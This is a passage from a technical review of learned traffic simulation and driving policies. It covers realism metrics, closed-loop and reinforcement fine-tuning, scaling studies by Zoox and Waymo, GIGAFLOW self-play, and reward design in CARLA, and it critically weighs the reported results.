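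The histograms also leave out timing. In the earlier example, a car that drives for four seconds and then stops gets the same speed likelihood as the real car, which stopped first and then drove, even though one of them might cause a crash at a junction.

Errors in the recordings are a bigger problem. In a sample of 5,000 scenes, Cornelisse found that 4.2% of the recorded tracks included a collision and 16.3% left the road. Lu, Zhu and Wang report a similar off-road rate of about 17%. Both rates are far higher than for the car that made the recordings, probably because Waymo knows that car's position much more precisely. Mislabelled car park exits may also explain some of the departures from the road. A simulated car has to repeat these apparent mistakes to get a perfect score.

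Cornelisse then scored an imaginary driver who follows the recorded paths exactly but never has a collision or leaves the road. This driver got only 0.72, which would rank 35th out of 36 on the leaderboard. *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (2025) describes the same problem in a trained model. In one scene, noise makes the recorded car appear to hit the edge of the road. A model trained with reinforcement learning avoids the edge and therefore scores much lower than its predecessor. A manual check found such cases in about 6% of scenes.

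The ranking can therefore differ from the one a safety engineer would choose. In tests by Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, SMART collided more often and completed fewer of its tasks than a policy trained by self-play with some human data, but it scored higher on realism (0.755 against 0.725).

### Drift, and closed-loop fine-tuning

MotionLM and SMART learn by behaviour cloning, so they also suffer from covariate shift. The decoder receives real past tokens in training but its own in simulation. Montali and colleagues found an example in Wayformer, a forecasting model whose score fell from 0.575 to 0.338 when it made ten new predictions a second instead of two. This was probably because its own errors entered its input five times as often.

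DAgger isn't practical here, because no expert could label the situations of millions of simulated cars and pedestrians. The recorded path can replace the expert only while the simulated car is still close to that path. If the real car turned left and the simulated one has gone straight on, steering the simulated car back towards the left turn would teach the model to drive unrealistically.

Zhang and colleagues keep the simulated car close to the recording with a method called CAT-K, short for "closest among top K". It starts from a model already trained by cloning and repeats these steps:

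1. At each half-second, find the K tokens to which the model gives the highest probability. Zhang and colleagues mostly use K = 32.
2. Of these, choose the one that brings the road user closest to its next recorded position, and move it there.
3. As the training target, take the token that would have brought it closest out of the whole vocabulary.
4. After simulating the whole scene, adjust the model to make the target tokens more probable.

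Suppose the real car made a tight left turn, and the model's two most probable tokens are, in order, "straight on" and "wide left". With K = 2, the car takes the wide left, while the target is the tight left. At the next step, the car is half a metre too far out, and the new target is whichever token best corrects that. Training therefore teaches the model to recover from errors it is likely to make. With K = 1, the car would have gone straight on and the recording would have been useless. With K equal to the whole vocabulary, the car would follow the recording as closely as the tokens allow, and the method would be ordinary cloning.

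On the leaderboard, CAT-K raised the score of the small SMART model from 0.7591 to 0.7702. Part of that gain came from other changes, including a better set of tokens, and careful tuning of the cloned model alone raised the score to 0.7671. In the fairest comparison, two copies of the same model were trained for five more rounds, one with more cloning and the other with CAT-K. On 880 validation scenes, the first scored 0.7590 and the second 0.7616. This gain is small, but about as large as the gain from making SMART 14 times bigger. Choosing at random among the five most probable tokens, without regard to the recording, lowered the score to 0.65.

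Zhang and colleagues also used the method, with K = 3, to train a policy for the ego vehicle. Its collision rate fell from 5.7% to 4.2% of the 880 scenes, or from about 50 scenes to 37. They also report 34% fewer departures from the road, but that is a drop from about five to three.

### Reinforcement fine-tuning

CAT-K still trains the model to match recorded movements, whereas reinforcement learning can reward the outcome of a whole simulation. However, realism is hard to define as a reward. In *Improving Agent Behaviors with RL Fine-Tuning for Autonomous Driving*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model of all road users in a scene with an objective based on distance from the recorded paths. Ahmadi and colleagues object that once a simulated car has left its recorded path, suddenly returning to it may be the least realistic thing it could do. When they fine-tuned SMART with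 a distance reward, the realism score barely changed (0.7804 before, 0.7801 after).

Pei and colleagues use the realism score itself as the reward. Their training has three stages after the initial cloning: 16 rounds of CAT-K, then reinforcement learning, then another 16 rounds of CAT-K to restore anything the model has forgotten. In the middle stage, the program simulates a scene, computes its realism score r and uses

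A = r − 0.77

as the advantage. The tokens in a simulation that scores above 0.77 become more probable, and those in one that scores below become less so. A KL penalty keeps the model close to the version that entered this stage.

It is unclear how much reinforcement learning contributed to SMART-R1's score of 0.7858. Ahmadi and colleagues rescored the older CAT-K model at 0.7856 with the 2025 weights, but they assumed perfect behaviour at red lights, which inflates its score. The improvement is probably real, since Pei and colleagues report that the three-stage training beat either method alone, but it can't be large.

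Ahmadi and colleagues changed the reward to make better use of each simulation. The realism score describes a set of futures, so it doesn't say which of them were good. Their program leaves out each future in turn and recalculates the score of the rest. The reward for future i is

Rᵢ = (average of all the leave-one-out scores) − (score without future i)

Suppose a set has four futures, and it scores 0.74, 0.76, 0.77 and 0.77 when each is removed in turn. The average is 0.76. The first future gets a reward of +0.02 because the set is worse without it, the second gets 0, and the other two get −0.01 each.

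One round of this training raised SMART's score on the test scenes from 0.7824 to 0.7867. It raised the score on the validation scenes by 0.0026, and each score had a standard error of about 0.0003. Rewarding the model only for avoiding collisions and staying on the road lowered the score to 0.7786. Nearly all of that drop came from the map features, which fits the finding that recorded cars often appear to leave the road when they haven't.

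Once researchers train a model on the metric, a higher score is weaker evidence of realism, because the model may have learned to match the metric's flaws. Ahmadi and colleagues acknowledge that scores may have levelled off partly because of the metric, not the quality of the simulators.

### From realistic traffic to a good policy

A realism score helps in choosing between simulators. It can show that simulated road users keep plausible speeds and distances and stay on the road about as often as recorded ones, at least for eight seconds. SUMO scores far lower than the learned models, which is good evidence that learned traffic is closer to the recordings.

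However, the score doesn't measure how the simulated agents would respond to an unfamiliar policy. Entrants in the challenge also control the recording car and are scored on how closely it resembles the human drive. The other road users therefore mostly encounter a car that behaves normally. A policy still being trained with reinforcement learning may stop for no reason or pull out at the last moment, and the recordings contain few examples of how people respond to that. Montali and colleagues suggest testing entries with planners that the entrants don't control.

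A flaw that hardly affects the average realism score can still matter in training. If simulated drivers yield slightly too readily, the score may barely change, but a policy trained among them can learn to push in everywhere. Simulated road users can also collide too often. The best 2023 entry had a collision likelihood of 0.893, which suggests that its road users collided in very roughly one simulated future in ten. A policy trained among them might become too cautious in ordinary traffic.

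Realistic traffic may also contain too few dangerous drivers to learn from. Montali and colleagues note that several entrants filtered out futures with collisions, although distracted drivers exist and a poor planner should sometimes crash into them. One solution is to make the traffic adjustable. Ahmadi and colleagues trained their model to send cars to chosen destinations, which cut the share that missed them from 16.6% to 9.2% and lowered the realism score by only 0.001. Lu, Zhu and Wang built a model with separate settings for safety, speed, acceleration and staying on the road, but it scored 0.7145 on realism, well below the leaders. In an early version, the setting for lower speed made 76% of the cars practically stop, so a setting can appear to work while producing useless traffic.

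Fu and colleagues' experiment is a more direct test of whether simulated traffic is good enough for training. Researchers can train a policy among one model's road users and test it among another's. If the policy collides much more often in the test, it has probably learned behavior that works only with the traffic it trained on.

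## What more data, larger models and more practice buy

Harmel and colleagues at Zoox kept the training method fixed and varied the amount of data and the size of the network. They trained eight policies on 600, 2,000 or 6,000 hours of human driving in San Francisco, using networks with 0.75, 2.5 or 25 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Each policy then practised for 2.5 billion steps in simulation with replayed traffic.

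### Zoox's eight policies

Training began with 20 passes of behaviour cloning over the recordings. The team also pretrained the critic, which estimates returns during reinforcement learning, because an untrained critic can make the first updates unstable. They replayed the human drives in the simulator, calculated the rewards each drive would have earned, and trained the critic to predict those returns.

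Reinforcement learning with PPO followed. Some GPUs ran the simulator with a copy of the policy while others updated the policy, and neither group waited for the other. This saves time, but the policy has usually changed by the time a simulated drive reaches the learner. A method called V-trace corrects for this by giving each action the weight

ρ = min(1, π(a | s) / μ(a | s))

where μ is the older copy that drove and π is the current policy. If the older copy braked with a probability of 0.5 and the current policy would do so with a probability of 0.1, the result of braking gets a fifth of its full weight. The upper limit, usually 1, stops a few unlikely actions from dominating an update.

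The table gives the failure rates in per cent on 10,000 ten-second scenes.

| Parameters | 600 hours | 2,000 hours | 6,000 hours | GPU hours per policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 million | 3.12 | 2.27 | 1.38 | 333–345 |
| 2.5 million | 1.92 | 1.19 | 1.14 | 805–975 |
| 25 million | not trained | 1.35 | 0.88 | 16,118–18,476 |

More data helped networks of every size, but very unevenly. The smallest network's failure rate fell by more than half when the data increased from 600 to 6,000 hours. For the middle network, going from 2,000 to 6,000 hours removed only five failures in 10,000 scenes.

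The largest network did worse than the middle one with 2,000 hours of data and better with 6,000. Harmel and colleagues conclude that a larger model helps only if there is enough data. Their evidence is thin, because they report one result per combination of network and dataset size, and chance could produce the two differences, which are 16 and 26 scenes. But *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* reports a similar result for a model of traffic. Beyond a certain size, doubling the parameters improved training accuracy by only 2%, and the model began to overfit even the largest dataset.

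With 6,000 hours of data, the largest network had a failure rate of 0.88%, compared with 1.14% for the middle one, but it needed 23 times as much GPU time.

All eight policies had the same amount of practice, so the grid can't show what more practice would do. Each trained for 2.5 billion steps, or about 69,000 hours of driving if a step is a tenth of a second. On that assumption, the policies trained on 600 hours of recordings drove the equivalent of the whole collection more than 100 times, and those trained on 6,000 hours did so about 12 times. The larger collections probably helped by adding new situations.

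### The 64% claim

Harmel and colleagues state that their best policy reduced the failure rate by 64% compared with the state of the art, by which they mean Waymo's results of 2022. The figure comes from

1 − 0.88 / 2.45 = 0.64

where 2.45% is the failure rate that Lu and colleagues measured for MGAIL, the adversarial imitation method. BC-SAC, Waymo's combination of imitation and reinforcement learning, failed in 2.81% of the same scenes, which would make the reduction 69%. The claim of 25% more progress also matches MGAIL (120.8% against 96.6%). MGAIL is a reasonable choice, as it had the lowest failure rate on ordinary scenes, but the 64% doesn't compare two ways of doing reinforcement learning.

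The bigger problem is that the two companies tested on different scenes. Harmel and colleagues followed Waymo's procedure as closely as they could, but they sampled their 10,000 ten-second San Francisco scenes from Zoox's private recordings. They also counted departures from the route, whereas Waymo counted departures from the road. This probably raised Zoox's failure rate, because the permitted lanes are so narrow at some junctions that human experts don't keep to them exactly.

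The reported failure rate is probably too low, because it comes from the same scenes that were used to choose the policy. The policy was tested on these scenes after every 20 million steps, about 125 times in all, and the version with the lowest failure rate was kept. When a test produces around 100 failures, equally good versions can easily differ by ten or so, and the best of many will look better than it is.

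Zoox's cloned policy failed in 19.85% of scenes and Waymo's in 3.64%, a more than fivefold difference that suggests the two tests may be far apart. Counting off-route events explains only part of this difference, because Zoox's policy collided in 10.32% of scenes. Either Zoox's test was harder or its cloning was much weaker. If the test was harder, 64% may understate the improvement. But that claim rests on a ratio of 2.8 between the two companies' results, and their results with the same basic method, cloning, differ by more than that.

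Comparing results within Zoox's own test is much more reliable. On the same scenes and with the same network, reinforcement learning reduced the failure rate from 19.85% to 0.88%. Red-light violations, which don't count as failures, fell from 2.08% to 0.28% of scenes, and stop-line violations from 2.47% to 0.02%. These are large improvements, although reinforcement learning started from a poor policy.

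Even the best result is far from safe driving. The policy collided in 46 of the 10,000 scenes, or once every 36 minutes over about 28 hours of driving. Some of these collisions are only cases where the corners of two bounding boxes overlapped or a replayed car failed to brake. Harmel and colleagues don't list a failure rate for the human drives, so it is unclear how many real mistakes remain. They write that comparing the policy's safety with that of human drivers would require a reliable way to validate the results.

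### Waymo's equal-compute curves

For *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues used about 75 times as much driving data as Zoox's largest experiment. They used 447,000 hours from Waymo's cars, all driven by human safety drivers rather than autonomously. They cut 30-second segments into 541 million overlapping examples, each with five seconds of history and 11 seconds of future to predict. Their models learn by imitation alone and follow the design of MotionLM, which predicts movement token by token. Each model predicts the movements of eight road users together.

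The study assumes that the prediction error, or loss, depends on the number of parameters N and the number of training examples D as follows:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The second term shrinks as the network grows, and the third shrinks as the network trains on more examples. E is the part of the loss that neither a larger network nor more examples can remove. The constants A, B, α and β depend on the task.

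With a fixed amount of computation, a developer has to choose between a larger network and more examples. Baniodeh and colleagues trained 84 models, with 0.9 to 118 million parameters, at seven levels of compute. At each level, the loss plotted against model size forms a U. Models on the left are too small to capture the patterns in the data, while those on the right use so much computation per example that they train on too few. The lowest point of a fitted parabola gives the best size for that amount of compute, C. Across the seven levels, the best choices grow as

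N ∝ C^0.63 and D ∝ C^0.44

With ten times the compute, the best model therefore has 10^0.63 ≈ 4.3 times as many parameters and trains on 10^0.44 ≈ 2.8 times as many examples. The exponents have stated errors of 0.08 and 0.06, so the first factor could range from 3.5 to 5.1 and the second from 2.4 to 3.2.

The exponents also imply that β/α in the loss formula is 0.63/0.44, or about 1.4. At the best size, moving a little compute from parameters to examples brings no gain. This holds at every level of compute only if A/N^α and B/D^β shrink in proportion to each other, so N^α has to grow in proportion to D^β. Because β is larger than α, the error from too few examples falls faster with more data than the error from too small a network falls with more parameters. The network therefore has to grow faster than the data to keep the two errors in balance.

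For the same compute, the best driving model is about a fiftieth the size of the best language model and trains on far more data. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that this is partly because most driving is uneventful, so a model needs many examples to learn rarer situations. Driving may also require less stored knowledge than language. A small model helps in a car, which must produce a new plan within a fraction of a second.

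Results for other parts of a driving system are less regular. *STELLAR* (2026), a study of models that detect objects around the car, did not find the strong scaling trends seen in language models. It attributes this to the quality of the automatic labels and the repetitiveness of driving data. It did find that, for a fixed amount of compute, a smaller model trained on more data performs better than a large model trained on little.

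### Why the loss may stop falling

A pure power law, L = aC^b with a negative b, would fall towards zero forever. Waymo's measurements curve away from that line at the highest levels of compute. Adding a constant describes them much better:

L(C) = aC^b + L∞

The constant L∞ looks like a floor, but its cause is uncertain. Some of it must come from real unpredictability. If a driver ahead doesn't signal and is equally likely to turn or go straight, the best any model can do is give each option 50%. This part of the floor doesn't necessarily limit how well a car can drive, since a policy can leave room for both.

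The rest may come from the study itself, and Baniodeh and colleagues mainly suspect its limited data, the overlap between examples and the simplified inputs. If they are right, richer inputs or new recordings would lower the floor, but more compute on the same examples would not.

### Drawing more plans from the same model

A developer can also use more computation while the model is running, by sampling more possible futures from it. If the model gives a sudden lane change a probability of 2%, a set of 16 samples misses it 72% of the time, while a set of 128 misses it only 8%.

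Baniodeh and colleagues sampled between 8 and 1,024 futures from each of three models and grouped them into six representative paths. The predictions improved with more samples, and a small model with many samples could match a larger one with few. However, each model reached a point where further samples improved the predictions little and switching to a larger model was more efficient. More sampling makes better use of what a model has learned, but it can't produce a future to which the model assigns almost no probability.

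The gain in closed-loop driving can be small. *DriveZero* (2026) gave a policy trained by reinforcement learning extra time to simulate several candidate actions five steps ahead. The policy's average score over six nuPlan tests rose from 93.01 to 93.57 out of 100.

### Learning from the other cars

A car that records its own driving also records the traffic around it. If a policy could learn from those other cars, developers would need fewer human drivers of their own and could perhaps prepare for a new city using someone else's recordings.

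Baniodeh and colleagues trained models to predict only the other road users, leaving the recording car's path out of the training targets. They then measured how well these models predicted the recording car. The models did fairly well without further training, and they improved with compute at a similar rate to models trained on that car's path. Ten miles of driving observed in other road users were worth about as much for training as two or three miles driven by the recording car.

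This ratio may be too optimistic for recordings from other sources, because all the data came from the sensors of Waymo's own cars. It also applies only to prediction, since nobody tested whether the models trained on observed traffic could drive.

### Waymo's closed-loop test

For the driving test, Baniodeh and colleagues gave each model a route to follow and briefly trained it further to plan for the ego vehicle alone, using the same amount of compute for every model. The policy then drove in 30-second scenes, choosing a new action ten times a second. Some of the other road users repeated their recorded movements, and others followed a learned behaviour model that could react.

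At every step, the policy drew 128 possible plans, and the program selected the plan y with the lowest value of

d(y) − α(p(y) − p̄)

where d(y) is the plan's average distance from all the plans drawn, p(y) is its progress along the route and p̄ is the average progress. The car carried out the first tenth of a second of that plan, and the process started again. The first term favours typical plans, and α (unrelated to the exponent in the loss formula) sets how strongly the choice favours progress. Suppose one plan has an average distance of 2.0 metres and gets 5 metres further than average, while another has a distance of 1.8 metres and makes average progress. With α = 0.1, the first plan wins by 1.5 to 1.8. With α = 0.02, it loses by 1.9 to 1.8.

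Models of different sizes might differ in how assertively they drive, which would distort the comparison. The researchers therefore adjusted α for each model until the ratio of scenes where it got much further than the human to scenes where it fell well short was about the same for all. A model with 30 scenes of each kind is as assertive by this measure as one with 10 of each, but the second drives more like the human.

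A scene counted as a failure if the policy caused a collision or made significantly more or less progress than the human. The number of failures fell as pretraining compute rose, and a power law plus a constant fitted the trend.

The count is an imperfect measure of safety. A car can fail because it waited for a larger gap than the human did, even if waiting was safer. It can also pass after running a red light, provided it keeps the human's pace and hits nothing. Baniodeh and colleagues don't say how many of the failures were collisions, so the larger models may have caused fewer collisions or may only have matched the human's pace more often. They could also be expected to match the human somewhat better, because that is what they learned to do.

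The test is still useful evidence about compounding errors. Each policy made 300 decisions per scene, enough for small prediction errors to build up, and the models that predicted better also stayed closer to the human drive. Because the models share one design, this result is easier to interpret than the usual comparison between unrelated planners, where open-loop and closed-loop scores often disagree.

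Results for camera-based policies are more mixed. *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) found that errors in predicted paths closely followed a power law as data increased, but that closed-loop driving did not keep improving indefinitely. For *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), Naumann, Gu and colleagues at NVIDIA trained policies on 16 to 8,192 hours of data and tested them in different regions from those used for training. According to the summary in *DriveVLA-W0* (2025), performance improved by roughly the same amount with each doubling of the data, in both open and closed loop. But the improvement isn't due to new data alone. Naumann and colleagues' schedule made 20 passes over the smallest dataset and two over the largest, so the policy trained on the largest also got about 51 times as much training.

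### Where cloning levels off

*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) shows more directly how closed-loop driving in GPUDrive changes with the number of recorded scenes used for training. Jeon, Kim and colleagues trained cloned policies on up to 80,000 scenes and reinforcement learning policies on up to 10,000, with three runs for each training set size. They left out scenes with traffic lights or overpasses. The table gives average rates in per cent on unseen scenes.

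| Method | Training scenes | Vehicle collisions | Off-road | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 100 | 18.3 | 35.2 | 30 |
| Cloning | 1,000 | 10.7 | 11.4 | 54 |
| Cloning | 10,000 | 7.3 | 6.7 | 62 |
| Cloning | 20,000 | 6.0 | 7.7 | 71 |
| Cloning | 80,000 | 7.3 | 6.5 | 59 |
| Reinforcement learning | 100 | 9.1 | 8.8 | 49 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1,000 | 6.0 | 7.7 | 88 |
| Reinforcement learning | 10,000 | 2.3 | 3.4 | 99 |

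Cloning improved quickly at first with more training scenes, then levelled off. Jeon and colleagues put the plateau at about 20,000 scenes, though most of the gain had come by 10,000. The share of goals reached fell beyond 20,000 scenes, but this may be chance, since the standard deviation between runs was as high as 17 percentage points at some dataset sizes.

This doesn't contradict Waymo's results, because the cloned network had 1.4 million parameters throughout. In Waymo's loss formula, adding data doesn't change the term A/N^α for a network of fixed size, so the network's improvement has to level off. Baniodeh and colleagues enlarged the model along with the data. Jeon and colleagues did not test whether a larger network would have kept improving.

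The form of a planner's output can also affect how much it gains from more data. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) compared planners that output a single path with diffusion planners, which can represent several distinct paths. The single-path planners improved more slowly after about 8,000 scenes, while the diffusion planners kept improving up to the largest dataset. With little data, the diffusion planners were worse. The form of the output can't fully explain the plateau in GPUDrive, because the cloned policy there could already represent several options.

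Jeon and colleagues also investigated what the policies had learned by training a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to read from a network's internal values where nearby vehicles would be one to four seconds later. Networks trained on more scenes held less information about distant vehicles that didn't matter, but they remained poor at singling out the vehicles about to come closest. In the cloned policy's collisions, information about the nearby vehicle became prominent only in the last second before impact, usually too late to avoid it. The reinforcement learning policy showed a similar pattern, though there were far fewer collisions to examine.

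In another test, both kinds of policy left the road more often when the researchers removed all other vehicles from the scenes, even though this should have made driving easier. The policies had apparently relied on other cars as a clue to where the road went or how to drive on it. The effect shrank with more training data but did not disappear. A policy with a better average score can therefore still have a weakness that appears only when the traffic changes.

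### More practice

The effect of practice is harder to isolate because researchers usually change something else at the same time. In the GPUDrive study, the reinforcement learning policies trained for 100 million steps on 100 scenes and for a billion steps on 10,000, so either the additional scenes or the additional practice could explain the improvement.

*CLEAR* (2026), which trains a camera-based policy by reinforcement learning, reports success rates of 0%, 14% and 25% after 10, 40 and 100 million samples. The batch size, which is the number of samples used in each round of learning, also grew from 1,024 to 16,384. Dividing the samples by the batch size gives about 9,800 rounds in the first two cases and 6,100 in the third. The policy therefore improved as each round used more samples, even though the number of rounds did not increase.

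The kind of practice matters too. In experiments by Rowe and colleagues, a camera-based policy trained by cloning alone stopped improving at around 100 million steps, while another, which also learned from situations its own driving had led to, kept improving.

### Beyond the measured range

Developers want scaling curves so they can predict the value of a larger model or another year of recordings before paying for it. A curve is most reliable for the kind of model, data and test it was measured with, and for sizes close to those measured.

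*How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* reports a rare direct test of a scaling prediction, although its models generate driving videos and do not drive. Besnier, Cao and colleagues (2026) fitted curves to models with up to 1.1 billion parameters and predicted that a model with 9 billion would reach a loss of 0.0753. It reached 0.0781, an error of 3.6%. But the 1.1-billion-parameter model had already reached 0.0828, so the loss fell by 0.0047, which is 63% of the predicted 0.0075. Besnier and colleagues think the improvement fell short because the large model was unstable in training and needed a lower learning rate.

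Formulas relating failures to compute can nearly agree within the measured range but differ greatly outside it. Suppose a policy fails in 100 test scenes at the lowest level of compute, in 80 with ten times as much and in 66 with a hundred times as much. A pure power law fits these numbers to within about one failure, and so does a curve that levels off at 40 failures. At ten thousand times the largest tested compute, the power law predicts 29 failures and the other curve predicts 45. The test results can't show which curve is right because, with so few failures, chance variation is much larger than the difference between the curves in the measured range.

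A small error in an exponent can also considerably change the estimate of how much data an improvement takes. Reducing a model's error by 5% takes 1.7 times as much data if the error falls as D^−0.1, and 2.8 times as much if it falls as D^−0.05.

Baniodeh and colleagues write that their compute levels span too narrow a range, little more than two orders of magnitude, to establish a power law for the driving metrics. Waymo's public summary, *New Insights for Scaling Laws in Autonomous Driving* (2025), is less cautious. It says that developers "can begin to know with certainty" that more and better data and larger models will improve performance, and that the closed-loop result suggests the same for real-world driving. That result came entirely from simulation, and the failure count included cars that had only driven faster or slower than the human.

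The loss also barely reflects rare events, because it is an average over all examples and most of them are uneventful. Besnier and colleagues found that training on 55 hours of video, repeated about 200 times, gave almost the same loss as training on 5,500 hours (0.0980 against 0.0939), though the larger collection surely contains many more unusual situations. If a few additional hours include the only example of a child running out from behind a bus, they may matter a great deal for safety while barely changing the loss.

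## Learning to drive by self-play, with little or no human data

Recordings of human driving contain few dangerous moments, however many hours a company collects. In self-play, the simulated drivers cause plenty at first, because each is a copy of the same untrained policy. The copies share one neural network, which learns from what happens to all of them. As the policy improves, so does the traffic around it, and the practice gets harder without anyone designing harder scenes. Pure self-play uses no recordings of human driving, so it is not obvious that the resulting policy can drive among people.

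### Why many conventions fit the same reward

In chess, where one side's gain is the other's loss, self-play can find moves that are strong against any opponent. Driving is different, because two drivers both gain by coordinating and can usually do so in more than one way. Suppose two cars meet on a narrow road without markings, and each can keep to its right or its left. Both earn 1 point if they pass each other and lose 1 point if they crash. If the current policy keeps right with probability p, a car that keeps right earns on average

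p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

and a car that keeps left earns 1 − 2p. If p happens to start slightly above a half, keeping right pays better, and training pushes p towards 1. If it starts slightly below, training pushes it towards 0. Either way the copies stop crashing and earn the full reward, but the second policy would run head-on into every human who keeps right. The self-play score is the same for both.

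In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse and colleagues point to the same problem in the card game Hanabi, the board game Diplomacy and simplified traffic games, where agents developed conventions that worked poorly with people. A policy rewarded only for reaching its destination safely might learn to drive there in reverse. Researchers have tried to fix these problems either by specifying more of the desired driving in the reward and varying the simulated drivers, or by adding some human data.

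### GIGAFLOW: 1.6 billion kilometres without human data

At Apple, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) took the first route in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*. Their simulator, GIGAFLOW, runs 38,400 worlds at once on eight GPUs, each world with up to 150 road users. Each world uses one of eight maps from the CARLA simulator, which GIGAFLOW also stretches, skews and mirrors. Road users are placed at random on the map, and each is given a destination. A full training run takes a trillion steps of 0.3 seconds each, 400 times as many as Zoox's policies had. The run covers about 9,500 years and 1.6 billion kilometres of driving in less than ten days. At the reported cost of under $5 per million kilometres, it costs about $8,000.

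The reward has nine terms, for such things as reaching goals, collisions, comfort, lane position and red lights. GIGAFLOW draws most of their weights at random for each driver. The penalty for a collision at speed v (in m/s), for example, is

R_collision = −(α + 0.1v)

with α between 0 and 3. At 10 m/s, a crash costs the most reckless driver 1 point and the most careful one 4. The policy receives its own weights as an input, so a single network learns to drive in many styles, and a user can later ask for a cautious driver without retraining. No driver can see the weights or destinations of the others, so it can't count on their courtesy.

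Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also wanted a policy that stays safe when other drivers don't cooperate. In training, up to 5% of drivers occasionally fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10% brake sharply for no reason. These drivers get no information about their own defect, and the policy learns only from the experience of the drivers around them.

Most driving is uneventful, and the critic soon predicts its outcome well. The advantage A is then close to zero and the example teaches the policy almost nothing. GIGAFLOW therefore discards every example for which

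|A| < 0.01 Ā_max

where Ā_max is a running average of the largest advantages. This removes about 80% of the examples and raises the training speed from 0.53 to 1.2 million steps per second. In a shorter comparison, the policy trained without this filter also levelled off at a lower standard of driving.

Some skills needed a lot of training. In one test, an obstruction forced several lanes of traffic to merge into one. After a billion training steps, the cars avoided collisions, but only those on the right got through. After 100 billion steps, all the cars got through.

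### How good is the GIGAFLOW policy?

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested one policy on three benchmarks without training it further on any of them. The comparison column gives the best earlier result they list.

| Test | GIGAFLOW | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA Leaderboard 1.0 routes, driving score | 93 | 90 |
| CARLA LAV routes, driving score | 99 | 94 |
| CARLA Longest6 routes, driving score | 92 | 83 |
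| nuPlan, reactive traffic, score | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| Waymax, scenes with a collision (%) | 0.43 | 4.59 |
| Waymax, scenes with a departure from the road (%) | 0.43 | 1.11 |

These are strong results for a policy trained without recorded driving, but the margins need careful interpretation. The policy was trained on variants of CARLA's maps, so the CARLA tests don't show how it handles unfamiliar roads. On Waymax, it was compared with the cloned policy from the simulator's baselines, which the developers deliberately kept simple. The GIGAFLOW test also used a version of Waymax with a fix for its rule-based cars, while the older results came from a version without it. The nuPlan result is the most convincing because the maps were new to the policy and the competition was strong, but the lead there is only 1.6 points.

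Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reviewed all 187 collisions on Waymax. They blamed 104 on rule-based cars moving in ways the policy could not avoid, such as swerving into the ego vehicle, and 78 on scenes that started with two road users already overlapping. That leaves five avoidable collisions in 44,097 scenes, or about one every 20 hours of driving. They judged that the policy was at fault in none of the 15 collisions on nuPlan.

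In both nuPlan and Waymax, the Intelligent Driver Model set the speed of the other cars, so the paper's abstract is misleading when it describes these tests as driving "amidst human drivers". The policy drove on real road layouts with realistic starting positions, but none of the other cars accelerated, hesitated or yielded as a human driver had done.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report that their policy drove over 3 million kilometres, or 17.5 years of driving, between incidents. They compare this with the human average of 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash in the United States. However, every other car in the test was a copy of the same policy, with its weights set for safety. The test also removed the random disturbances to the cars' movements, used orderly traffic lights, and included no road user smaller than 2 by 1.5 metres, which rules out pedestrians. The figure is good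 evidence that the policy is consistent with itself over long drives, but it can't be compared with human crash rates.

GIGAFLOW's score of 0.62 in the 2023 version of the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge is a better sign of how human its driving looks. In the same comparison, the best model trained on recordings scored 0.659 and the recorded drivers scored 0.722. But even a policy under which nobody moves gets 0.50, so the scale is compressed. GIGAFLOW fell furthest behind the recorded drivers on speed, scoring 0.26 against their 0.56.

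Later work has criticised GIGAFLOW as too uniform. *SHRED* (2026) objects that the simulator's pedestrians and cyclists move by the same vehicle model as cars, and gives each type of road user its own movements, rewards and goals. *TerraZero* (2026) makes a similar criticism and also objects to the synthetic maps.

### Why a simpler reward can scale better

GIGAFLOW's nine reward terms took work to design, and rewards of this kind can fail in unexpected ways. Jaeger and colleagues studied Roach, an older CARLA policy whose reward gives the car points at every step for matching the speed, position and direction set by a rule-based planner. At a red light the target speed is zero, which is easy to match. Lights in CARLA stay red for a long time and green only briefly, so some of the policies learned to wait through the green and collect more easy points at the next red.

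Their own method, CaRL, replaces this with

rₜ = RCₜ · ∏ pₜ − T

where RCₜ is the percentage of the route the car covers in step t. Each factor pₜ is 1 if the car respects a soft rule, such as the speed limit, and smaller if it doesn't. A collision or another major violation ends the drive, and T subtracts a further point for collisions and red lights. A car that covers 0.2% of its route in a step earns 0.2 points, or 0.1 if it breaks a rule with a factor of 0.5. If it crashes halfway, it loses the chance to earn the remaining 50 points. The whole route is worth 100 points at most, so standing still can never pay.

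CaRL trains one car among the simulator's own traffic, so it isn't self-play. It is relevant because PPO needs large mini-batches (many examples per update) to spread training efficiently over many processors. Jaeger and colleagues compared the two rewards at two mini-batch sizes, with five training runs each. The table gives CARLA driving scores.

| Reward | 256 examples per update | 1,024 examples per update |
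|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 | 2 |
| CaRL | 21 | 38 |

With large mini-batches, the Roach reward produced policies that stood still on many routes while earning points for position and direction. Jaeger and colleagues suspect that averaging over more examples removes the random variation that would otherwise help the policy escape this behavior. They then increased training from 10 million to 300 million samples and the mini-batch size to 16,384, which raised the score of a slightly modified version from 31 to 64. Because both changed together, the gain can't be attributed to longer training alone.

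On nuPlan, with 500 million samples, CaRL scored 91.3 in replayed traffic and 90.6 in reactive traffic. Diffusion Planner, the best earlier learned planner in the comparison, scored 89.6 and 82.7. The rule-based PDM-Closed scored higher than either, with 92.8 and 92.1. GIGAFLOW's 93.8 in reactive traffic is the highest of the four, but it took 2,000 times as many steps as CaRL.

Simple rewards may not always have an advantage. GIGAFLOW also used PPO, with mini-batches of 256,000 and a reward that summed nine terms, and it didn't get stuck. Its rewards for lane position are tiny compared with the one point for reaching a goal, so the balance between the terms may matter more than their number. A simple reward also leaves more driving conventions undefined. For example, rewarding a car for completing its route doesn't determine which of two cars should go first.

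### A pinch of human data

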